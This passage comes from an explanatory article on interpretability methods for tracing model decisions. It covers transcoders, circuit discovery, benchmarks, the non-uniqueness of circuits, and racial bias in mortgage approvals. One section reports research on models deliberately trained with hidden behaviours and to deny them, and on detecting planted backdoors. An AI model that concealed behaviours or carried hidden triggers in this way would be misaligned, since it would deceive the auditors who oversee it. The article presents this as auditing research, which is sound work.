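Calculating both tables in full would take a great deal of computation for a large model. Multiplying each by the same random vector v and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant, and takes little computation. In the absolute-value network, this removed the memorisation feature, although some of the features involved in p still differed slightly from the expected ones.

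The same comparison would show, without any new files, that M′ = 2s − 3 computes the margin differently from the original. For the comparison applicant, an extra point of either s or d raises the original margin by 2. In the replacement, an extra point of s also adds 2, but an extra point of d adds nothing.

A transcoder can score well on this test without recovering the true mechanism if it learns features with large weights that are barely active. Such features change the slopes while adding little to the sparsity penalty. A penalty closer to a simple count of active features makes this harder. With superposition, one feature may be spread over ten neurons that also represent other things. The original Jacobian then includes small effects from those other things, which a good transcoder shouldn't copy. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and recommends matching Jacobians more closely,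 but not perfectly.

### How a cross-layer transcoder skips a step

A cross-layer transcoder can go wrong in more ways, because a feature that reads from one layer can write to all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, demonstrates this with a network whose steps the researchers set by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1. XOR is true when two inputs differ, so the answer is true only when both pairs differ.

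The first MLP has four neurons, which check the two pairs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second MLP has one neuron, which combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a and b | c and d | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | Differ | 1 | 1 | 1 (true) |
| Differ | Same | 1 | 0 | 0 (false) |
| Same | Differ | 0 | 1 | 0 (false) |
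| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 (false) |

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both MLPs' outputs perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure it used no second-layer features. Four first-layer features each detected one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer together. Four others detected pairs with matching values and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. A trace would show the inputs leading straight to the answer, as in a lookup table.

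In the real network, the answer depends on the values the first MLP passes to the second, and cutting that connection destroys the answer. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network captured this dependence, since its second-layer feature read only from e, f, g and h.

The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because the first-layer features have to be active anyway to reproduce the first MLP's output. Having them also write the final answer adds less to the penalty than activating another feature in the second layer. If the penalty only counts active features, the extra output adds nothing. In Ameisen and colleagues' design, the penalty also depends on the combined length of a feature's output vectors, but this length grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. Nine output vectors of length 1 at right angles in the combined space have a combined length of √9 = 3, so one feature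 writing to nine layers is penalised much less than nine separate features.

A lending model might first calculate an applicant's debt-to-income ratio and then use it to assess the risk. A cross-layer graph could leave out the ratio and show debt and income leading directly to the denial. An analyst would then have no reason to test the step where the model assessed the risk.

### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

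If the penalty has this effect in general, cross-layer transcoders should rely heavily on early features. The researchers found this in GPT-2 small, where they trained both types of transcoder with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active at a time. The first layer of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer version, all layers had similar numbers of active features.

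In the per-layer attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, contributions to the model's top answer built up steadily over the layers, while in the cross-layer graphs nearly all of them came from features in the first two layers. This difference is weaker evidence against the cross-layer graphs than it looks, because a cross-layer transcoder is supposed to represent a repeated feature once, at the layer where it first appears. Early features would therefore dominate to some extent even in a faithful graph.

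The MIT software licence is a more telling case. Gemma 2 2B can complete it from memory, and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs and features for words related to selling. The verb features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and to none of 20 control prompts. Steering the verb features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up.

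The researchers couldn't find a counterpart to these verb features in the cross-layer graph, which made the prediction look like pure memorisation. The cross-layer and per-layer graphs therefore imply different behaviour on an unfamiliar licence. But the true mechanism is unknown. The researchers accept that the model may use a lookup table, and that the intermediate steps may be an artefact of the per-layer transcoder.

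Newer results only partly fit the explanation. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B with exactly 360 active features per token, and training could distribute them freely over 36 layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 of them despite being easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues explain the early surplus the same way: early features can write to later layers with little downside. However, the largest share went to a middle layer, and between layers 5 and 27, layers that were harder to reconstruct generally received more features. In GPT-2, the largest share went to the first layer.

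Their transcoder also produced graphs with smaller error shares than the alternatives they tested. Smaller error shares are useful for tracing, but they don't show whether a transcoder skips steps, because the XOR transcoder skipped steps and had no errors.

### Does it matter if the outputs are right?

Readers of an early account of the XOR experiment questioned how much it proves. One argued that a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. The researchers agreed that this would be a good test but disagreed that it defines faithfulness. Two models can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, but a description of how one works would be wrong about the other.

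Both positions have some merit for a lender. If the lender uses the graph only to predict decisions on new files, correct predictions may be enough. But if the lender uses it to explain a denial or decide which internal feature to edit, a skipped step matters even when every prediction is right, because the edit may fail.

Another reader thought the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers replied that missing intermediate features was their point, but agreed that they needed more cases. They also acknowledged that lookup tables are easy to learn for 16 inputs but may be impractical for real text.

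They considered it most promising to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to, so that writing to nine layers would carry about nine times the penalty of writing to one. One reader had already tried something similar on Qwen 3 models and seen little change in how active features were distributed. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, though it could still skip steps within that range.

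### Comparing graphs with interventions

The true steps are unknown in real language models, but researchers can still check whether the graph correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that intervening on a replacement model should have the same effect as intervening on the original.

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed in the original model. They compared these effects with the influence that the graphs assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which links to test first. But Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it doesn't show whether the sizes are right, and the comparison ignored whether each effect was positive or negative.

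The researchers also made the same small changes to the original model and the local replacement model, with attention fixed in both. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With each further layer, the effects gradually matched less well in direction, and their size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that freezing the rescaling of the residual stream causes much of the error in size. Per-layer transcoders matched the original model about as well in direction.

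These results support short links more than long paths. If a graph connects a name at layer 3 to a "high risk" feature at layer 25, the analyst should remove the name feature from the original model and check whether the "high risk" feature changes. The test should let attention respond to the removal. Ameisen and colleagues warn that when attention is fixed, steering tests are almost guaranteed to confirm a direct link between two features, because they measure nearly the same sum that produced the link.

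*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes another check, which compares three ways of running the replacement:

- Replace one MLP at a time and leave the rest of the model alone.
- Replace every MLP, but give each replacement the input it would have had in the original model.
- Replace every MLP and let errors in early layers affect later ones.

A replacement that reproduced each MLP's computation exactly would give similar results all three ways, so a large disagreement is a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the XOR transcoder would pass on all 16 inputs because its outputs are perfect.

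### Circuits that researchers built in

Researchers can test a tracing method more directly on a model whose circuit they already know. A tool called Tracr can produce such a model by compiling a program into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike those of ordinary models. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead provides 86 small transformers trained to follow known circuits, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on the repeated-name task.

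Each step of the program is assigned to a part of the transformer. In interchange training, the researchers copy a step's value from one input to another and reward the transformer for changing its answer in the same way the program does. Unassigned parts can still affect the output, so Gupta and colleagues added a penalty whenever copying a value into one of them changed the answer. Their 16 main models passed both tests on all validation examples.

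They then tried several methods for finding the circuits. The best was ACDC, which goes through the connections one by one and removes those that barely affect the output, although integrated gradients did about as well statistically. Simply multiplying the gradient by the change did poorly. The models are tiny and each performs a single task, so success on the benchmark doesn't guarantee that a method will work on a large model. The researchers treat the benchmark as a minimum standard, because a method that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on a large model.

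*MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, includes its own model with a planted circuit for the repeated-name task. The table shows each method's chance of ranking a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing should give about 0.5.

| Method for scoring connections | Score |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 |
| Gradient × change, average values | 0.78 |
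| Learned selection of connections | 0.74 |
| Gradient × change, comparison values | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Replacing one connection at a time | 0.28 |

Even the best method ranked a false connection above a true one about 19% of the time. A model has far more false connections than true ones, so errors at that rate can put many false connections near the top of the list.

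The last row is the most surprising, because on the same task in GPT-2 this method's circuits matched the model's behaviour better than any other method's. *MIB* suggests that the method's low score could come from using fewer examples, or from testing connections separately when their effects depend on one another. It's hard to tell from one planted model, but the result shows that a method can find circuits that behave correctly in one model and still do worse than guessing at finding the true connections in another.

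### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

Circuit scores can also be misleading. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made altered copies of the known circuits in ten InterpBench models by swapping some of each circuit's parts for parts outside it, keeping the size the same. They scored each circuit by replacing everything outside it and measuring how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They also checked how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts.

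In comparisons between a known circuit and an altered copy, the worse circuit got the better score 0% to 9.3% of the time, depending on the model, when the replacement values came from other prompts. When the replacement values were zeros, the range was 0% to 77.2%. In one model, the worse circuit got the better score in 71.7% of comparisons using zeros, and the circuits with better scores gave the model's answer 61 percentage points less often than those with worse scores.

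Geng and colleagues think this happens because the parts of a circuit still receive signals from outside it. Replacing those signals changes the conditions in which the circuit works, and a worse circuit may perform better under the new conditions. To test this, they took 100 wrong choices and restored some of the original outside signals to both circuits, which reversed the choice in 96 cases. This is another reason to use values from real comparison files instead of zeros when tracing a loan decision.

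Their results also show that the wrong circuit can produce the correct behaviour. On one InterpBench model, the known circuit gave the full model's answer on 97.8% of new prompts. The 30 circuits found with integrated gradients averaged 100%, so none of them can be the known circuit. An analyst who didn't already know the correct circuit would have good reason to prefer them.

### Known features

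Recovering the right connections isn't much use if the features are wrong. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer language model for children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP are active at any token. Each active neuron adds a known vector to the residual stream, so a dictionary's features can be checked against those vectors. Most of the neurons are also easy to interpret. For example, there is one for loud noises and one for the moral at the end of a story.

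The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active. For each neuron's output vector, they found the closest learned vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. This supports using transcoders for tracing, but it also shows that a low reconstruction error doesn't ensure that the learned vectors closely match the true ones. The transcoder's error was only about 1%, yet an average similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

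Korznikov and colleagues tested both methods under unusually favourable conditions. An analyst working with an ordinary model doesn't know how many features to look for, or even whether the model computes with a fixed set of them.

### Planting a rule and looking for it

The test closest to a loan investigation is to train a decision rule into a language model and see whether someone can find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 models and trained the models not to admit them. An AI investigator then questioned each model and could use one other tool. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

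It succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents describing the behaviour and with the weaker of two methods for preventing confessions. These tools made almost no difference on models trained with examples of the behaviour.

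Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes failed to use helpful evidence that the tools revealed, so these rates don't measure the tools' accuracy. They also don't measure false findings, because a run can count as successful even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. A lender who acted on all ten would mostly be correcting things the model never did.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) does report false positives. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The best feature from an SAE trained on activation differences was active on 25% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. These figures depend heavily on the threshold, which was set so that each feature counted as active on exactly 5% of prompts. Since 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, no feature could have detected it in more than a quarter of them. More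 meaningfully, one feature's strongest activations all fell on prompts with the trigger, while the best feature from a crosscoder, another type of dictionary, almost never detected it.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) planted a mechanism more like a lending policy by training GPT-4o to give particular weights to different attributes when making choices. It then asked the model what weights it used. The reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54. Before this training, the model's reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10, so the trained model wasn't just guessing what sensible weights would be. The experiment tested the model's reports, not internal traces, but known weights would work equally well for scoring a trace.

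None of these experiments trained a model to follow a known lending rule and then measured how often an attribution graph showed it. An analyst could do this by training 20 copies of a lending model to penalise applicants who work for a particular employer, and another 20 on similar files without the penalty. The analyst would change the employer in some files to confirm that the first 20 had learned the rule. Someone who doesn't know which copies have the rule would then trace a set of denials from each copy.

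Suppose the traces attribute the decision to the employer in 16 of the 20 copies with the planted rule and 5 of the 20 without it. The method then detects 80% of planted rules and gives a false alarm in 25% of copies without one. If one in ten real lending models had such a rule, tracing 100 models would produce about 8 correct findings and 22 or 23 false ones, so only about a quarter of the findings would be correct.

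The training method could change these rates, as it did in *AuditBench*. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it's unclear whether results on planted behaviours carry over to ones that arise naturally. The analyst should therefore plant the rule in several ways, including some that leave it weak or mixed with legitimate reasons for denial, and report both rates for each version.

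## Whether another analyst would find the same trace

Suppose two analysts trace the toy approver's decision on the applicant with s = 2 and d = 2. One reports the circuit {s} and concludes that good credit produced the approval, while the other reports {d} and concludes that low debt did. The two circuits share no feature, but each has a circuit faithfulness score of 1 because either feature alone keeps the margin at +1.

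An explanation is identifiable if the accepted tests rule out every alternative to it. If the faithfulness score is the only test, this approval has no identifiable explanation. Adding the circuit completeness score eliminates {s} and {d} but leaves {s, d} and {s, d, n}. Preferring smaller circuits then leaves only {s, d}.

Even then, the analysts could disagree about what the circuit does. One might say that the model adds up the evidence until it reaches a cap, and the other that it approves anyone with good credit or low debt. Both rules fit every applicant whose s and d are either 0 or 2. An applicant with s = 1 and d = 0 would distinguish the two rules, because the capped sum gives a margin of −1, while the either-or rule can only give +1 or −3.

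An explanation can be repeatable, meaning the same procedure returns it every time, without being identifiable. A program that tries s, d and n in order and stops at the first with a perfect faithfulness score will always return {s}, even though {d} passes the same test. An explanation can also be identifiable but inaccurate. If the analyst's dictionary had no debt feature, {s} would be the only single feature to pass, but the explanation would still leave out debt.

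### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a tiny network, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. They ran each circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each neuron in these circuits, they then looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

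They also started from the algorithm instead of the circuit, writing down two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looking for neurons that behaved like those gates under interchange. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different assignments of gates to neurons, so a perfect interchange result did not show which algorithm the network used.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of interpretations but still left more than one.

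The circuit count is high partly because the test checked only whether each circuit was sufficient when run by itself. The same test would accept {s} in the toy approver. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation always has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that works. But if one analyst tells a rejected applicant that the reason was credit and another says it was debt, the applicant needs to know whether both are right.

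### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits, using the repeated-name task and a completeness test. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name on every prompt but shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either one. Removing either circuit lowered the model's accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing between the two names.

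This overlap understates how much the circuits have in common. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit across 20 searches, only 11 appeared in every circuit. But those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7%. If the searches had found unrelated mechanisms, the few connections they shared would probably not have been enough to do the task.

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that even these three connections are not essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When they separated the prompts by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each order that used none of the three. When they treated both orders as one task and excluded the three connections, no circuit they found exceeded 80% accuracy.

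Whether there is a common core therefore depends partly on how the analyst defines the task. A lender's analyst must likewise decide whether to trace salaried and self-employed applicants together.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Two circuits that look different can work the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from earlier in a sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" they would continue with "D". The researchers built one set of sequences from words in each of four frequency ranges, and a fifth set from a mix. For each set, they extracted three circuits per model, 75 in total. The copying rule is the same for rare and common words, so differences between the circuits need not reflect different mechanisms.

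In the largest model, circuits from the same frequency range overlapped by only 38.5%, and circuits from different ranges overlapped by an average of 36.6%. Most of the difference between circuits from different ranges therefore came from rerunning the search on new examples. An analyst who compared only those circuits could mistake it for a difference in how the model copies rare and common words.

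The researchers then added the connections that appeared for only one set of words to those that appeared for all five. The extra connections improved performance on the other sets 81% to 97% as much as on the set they came from, depending on the model, which suggests they weren't specialised. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

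They also copied the residual stream at the final token from one sequence into another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied value at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two sequences came from the same frequency range.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that different components carried out these two rules. The parts of a circuit specific to one rule did not help with the other.

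Some differences between circuits do matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) split several tasks into variants and tested circuits from one variant on another. The circuits remained faithful in fewer than half of the pairs. In some pairs from the repeated-name task, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant.

When two applicants have different traces, the analyst can test each circuit on the other applicant's file. If both circuits reproduce both decisions, the difference between the traces is weak evidence that the model treated the applicants differently.

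### Filing a trace as evidence

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation that includes each system's general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (August 2026) asked whether two competent analysts using the same software would file the same statement about the same model.

The study used GPT-2 small and the repeated-name task. It varied seven choices, including how to score connections, what values to use for ablation, how to measure performance and where to set the cutoff for the circuit. Every option came from published work, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance. One scoring method crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the cutoff. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominated and how large the circuit was.

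Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of analyses, attributed the behaviour to a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, attributed it to a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if the most common version accounts for a set share of analyses. The 41.1% share is far below even the most lenient threshold, 80%.

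Much of the disagreement comes from how much of the model each analyst chose to include, since circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. Leaving size out of the statement and comparing only circuits of the same size lowered the disagreement rate to 27.1%. At equal sizes, the discovered circuits also disagreed less often than random ones. Still, disagreement about the layers more than a quarter of the time would be a problem for an audit.

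Using the same performance measure lowered the disagreement rate more than any other single choice, but the rate was still 59.4%. Using the same random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, barely changed the rate. An analyst who reran a trace with ten different seeds and got the same result each time would have missed most of the variation.

Statements about early or late layers are also far from reasons an applicant could use. Statements about debt or income could be more or less stable than these.

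### Why the June and August results differ

Bayat Makou and colleagues' findings suggest that Mahale's circuits may be interchangeable, so the different statements may describe the same mechanism. To test this, Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

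The two studies may conflict largely because they compared different kinds of circuits. Almost all of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits recovered at least 80% of the original model's accuracy. Mahale's set included 2,492 circuits with only ten connections, and average accuracy rose with circuit size from 51%, about what guessing would give, to 95%. Circuits with chance-level accuracy agree only by chance, so their disagreement does not show that the model has several mechanisms. About half of Mahale's circuits had qualified based on how much damage their removal caused, and a circuit can pass that test without being able to do the task alone.

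The measure of agreement matters too. Mahale's circuits agreed on up to 92% of prompts at the largest sizes, similar to the 78% to 93% that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in their four larger models. But two circuits that are each right 95% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, would agree on

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

of prompts. High raw agreement is therefore weak evidence that circuits are interchangeable. A low kappa between two accurate circuits shows mainly that they make different mistakes. Bayat Makou and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from moving connections and internal values between conditions, which Mahale did not do.

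The two studies also used different tasks and varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept the method fixed and changed the words in a simple copying task. Mahale changed the method on the repeated-name task, where the model may use different routes for different name orders. Running the transfer tests on Mahale's more accurate circuits would show whether the two studies really disagree.

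The choice of unit can affect how consistent traces look, though it does not explain the conflict, since both studies traced connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built a separate circuit for each prompt in six tasks, using five models and keeping the top 10% of units. When the units were heads and MLP blocks ranked by integrated gradients, a median of 88.6% of the components in a prompt's circuit appeared in at least half of the task's circuits, compared with 3.9% for individual neurons.

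The coarser circuits were consistent partly because the same MLP blocks appeared in every task. Ablating a coarse circuit from another task lowered accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task. If two analysts name the same MLP blocks in a loan decision, they may therefore have found parts that the model uses for almost everything.

Li and Subramani also compared integrated gradients with RelP. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23% on average, while integrated gradients' circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. For circuits made of neurons, the two methods' average overlap on the same task was 16%.

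### Several groups of neurons can reverse the same answer

Goodfire, an interpretability company, changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested how much of such a group is necessary and whether other neurons could have the same effect.

Yavuz used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character in The Lion King. The intermediate answer is Simba, and the correct final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about the intermediate step alone. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

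Changing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did. Changing only some of the 12 was usually enough. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest successful subset had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the model's preference.

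These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the margin between the correct and intermediate answers was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results and calls the finding exploratory.

A simple example makes the pattern plausible. Suppose each of 12 neurons can lower the margin by 1 point. Reversing an answer with a margin of 3.5 takes any four of them, so the 12 contain three non-overlapping groups that can each reverse it. Reversing an answer with a margin of 7.5 takes eight, and any two groups of eight must share at least four neurons. Finding separate groups therefore doesn't show that the model has a backup mechanism, because a close decision can produce them too.

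A borderline loan decision probably has several groups of features that could each reverse it, so calling one of them the reason would be arbitrary. The analyst can instead report how far each group moves the margin. There may also be more such groups than a test like Yavuz's can show, because the test covers only subsets of the neurons chosen at the start.

### How the replacement value changes the result

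Two analysts can get different scores for the same circuit if they ablate it differently. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices in the design of an ablation test, including the replacement value, the token positions and whether to ablate components or connections. It compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same set of choices.

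The original circuit for the repeated-name task, for example, had a published faithfulness score of 87%. The researchers who found it replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over other prompts. A forum post with the same title as Miller and colleagues' paper reports that the score rose as the average covered more prompts, and that an average over only about four prompts reproduced the 87%. The score was also higher for one order of the names than for the other.

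The choice of replacement value matters because different values remove different information. Setting a unit to zero removes everything it contributes, while replacing it with its value from another file removes only what differs between the files. In the toy approver, suppose the −3 is really −5 + 2k, where k responds to the words "loan application" and equals 1 on every file. Setting k to 0 lowers the approved applicant's margin from +1 to −1 and reverses the decision, but copying k from any other applicant's file changes nothing.

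Yavuz found a real case like this in Qwen3-0.6B, using ten questions about capital cities with two possible answers each. Setting 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other questions had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same on every question. The group had passed several common checks. Zeroing random neurons had no effect, and zeroing the same 12 also lowered the margin on ten new questions. The model relied on these neurons, but there was no evidence that they helped it identify the right capital.

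The replacement value can also change which circuit a search finds. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran ACDC on the repeated-name task, using the same cutoff each time. The circuits averaged 353 connections when the replacement values came from other prompts and 2,195 when they were zeros.

Analysts also choose which connections to leave intact when they test a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections that appeared for all five sets of words by keeping either only those connections or every outgoing connection from the same components. Keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. An analyst who did this could report a nearly perfect circuit when the listed connections did little on their own.

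To explain why one applicant got a loan and another did not, an analyst would naturally use values from the comparison file. Zeros are more useful for finding parts that the model needs for every application. If the two tests give different results, the analyst should report both.

### Checking a trace against other analyses

Before tracing, the analyst should fix the prompt, comparison case, scoring method, units, replacement values and circuit size, as well as the alternatives to try. Each alternative should be a choice that another competent analyst could defend.

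For a claim about many applicants, the analyst should also repeat the trace on different samples of files. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 new samples from the same data, allowing repeats, and reran the whole circuit search on each. They found that small changes in data or settings could produce very different circuits, and recommend reporting this variation routinely. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting the circuit at least three times, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the connections that appear in most of the extractions. For a single applicant, the analyst can vary the comparison file and the wording of the prompt instead, since there is no sample to redraw.

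Circuits that fail to reproduce the decision should not count as competing explanations, so the analyst should remove them before comparing the rest and report how many were removed. The analyst can then run the transfer test on the remaining circuits, since two circuits that share few features may still do the same job.

Keeping only the features that most traces agree on can remove features that substitute for each other. Suppose ten traces of the toy approver return {s} five times and {d} five times. Neither feature has a majority, so the final report would be empty. The analyst should look for features that replace each other across traces and ablate them together, which here would show that either good credit or low debt was enough for approval.

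| Result across analyses | What the analyst can report |
|---|---|
| Most traces include the feature, and removing it always lowers the margin | The decision depends on the feature under every method tried |
| Two features alternate, and only removing both lowers the margin | Either feature is enough |
| Zeros change the margin, but values from the comparison file do not | The model needs the feature, but the feature does not explain the difference between the applicants |
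| Only one scoring method finds the feature | The finding depends on the method and needs a direct test |

The analyst can also report the share of analyses that support the main conclusion, as Mahale proposes. If debt is the main reason for a denial in 17 of 20 analyses, the share is 85%, which meets a threshold of 80% but not one of 90%. The share depends on which analyses the analyst includes, so adding several near-copies of one method could raise it without making the conclusion more reliable.

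All 20 analyses could also agree because they share a flaw, such as a dictionary with no feature for the applicant's name. So at least one analysis should use a dictionary trained from a different random seed, and another should use the model's own neurons.

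## A worked case: mortgage approvals and applicants' names

In May 2026, Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England published *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, which combines an ordinary fairness test of mortgage decisions with edits inside the model. They created 1,500 pairs of synthetic applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. Each group had 15 names.

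The researchers gave the applications to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 48 layers, and allowed only two answers, "A" for approve and "B" for deny. The decision margin is therefore the logit for "A" minus the logit for "B".

### Almost no gap in approvals

The model approved 409 of the 1,500 applications with White-associated names (27.27%) and 407 of the 1,500 with Black-associated names (27.13%). The name changed the decision in 22 pairs. In 12 of them, the model approved only the application with the White-associated name, and in the other 10, only the one with the Black-associated name. This difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.83). The two groups also had similar margins at each level of credit score.

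These counts give a 95% interval for the gap from about 0.5 percentage points in favour of Black-associated names to 0.7 points in favour of White-associated ones. Che and Li's rule is to test features only when the interval for the natural contrast excludes zero. This interval includes zero, so the analysis of the average gap would stop here, with almost no gap to attribute to features. The 22 pairs still give a trace something to explain, because changing the name reversed a decision in each of them.

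The answer format may have influenced which applications were borderline. Before instruction training, the same model approved every application, and Tripathy and Buckmann think it did so simply because it tended to answer "A". If some of that tendency remained in the trained model, it would affect both groups equally but shift the point at which a denial becomes an approval.

### A difference that grows through the layers

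To find out whether the model still distinguished the two groups internally, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the final token. At each layer, they averaged the difference within pairs:

μ = mean of (vector with Black-associated name − vector with White-associated name)

The length of μ rose from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as the model amplifying a racial signal and then suppressing it just before it answers.

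The raw length of μ exaggerates its growth, because the residual stream also gets larger. μ was about 1% of the size of the individual vectors both at layer 24, where it starts to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks. The final drop may come from the model's final rescaling. If the last measurement was taken after that step, the whole vector has shrunk, and a shorter μ doesn't mean that the model removed anything.

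As a placebo test, the researchers repeated the measurement with pairs whose names both came from the same group. The average difference was much smaller, even relative to the size of the stream. This is good evidence that μ reflects something that separates the two lists of names, not just a difference between any two names. The lists may not differ by race alone, since they could also differ in how common the names are or what social class they suggest.

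### Steering the approvals

The researchers then took 100 of the pairs. In these, the model had approved 32 applications with White-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names. They added or subtracted between 5 and 40 times μ, one layer at a time.

Adding μ at layers 18 to 24, at the highest strength, turned almost all of the 32 approved applications with White-associated names into denials. The same edit had little effect in early or late layers. Subtracting μ from denied applications with Black-associated names reversed far fewer decisions. Adding μ to denied applications with White-associated names, or subtracting it from approved applications with Black-associated names, also had little effect.

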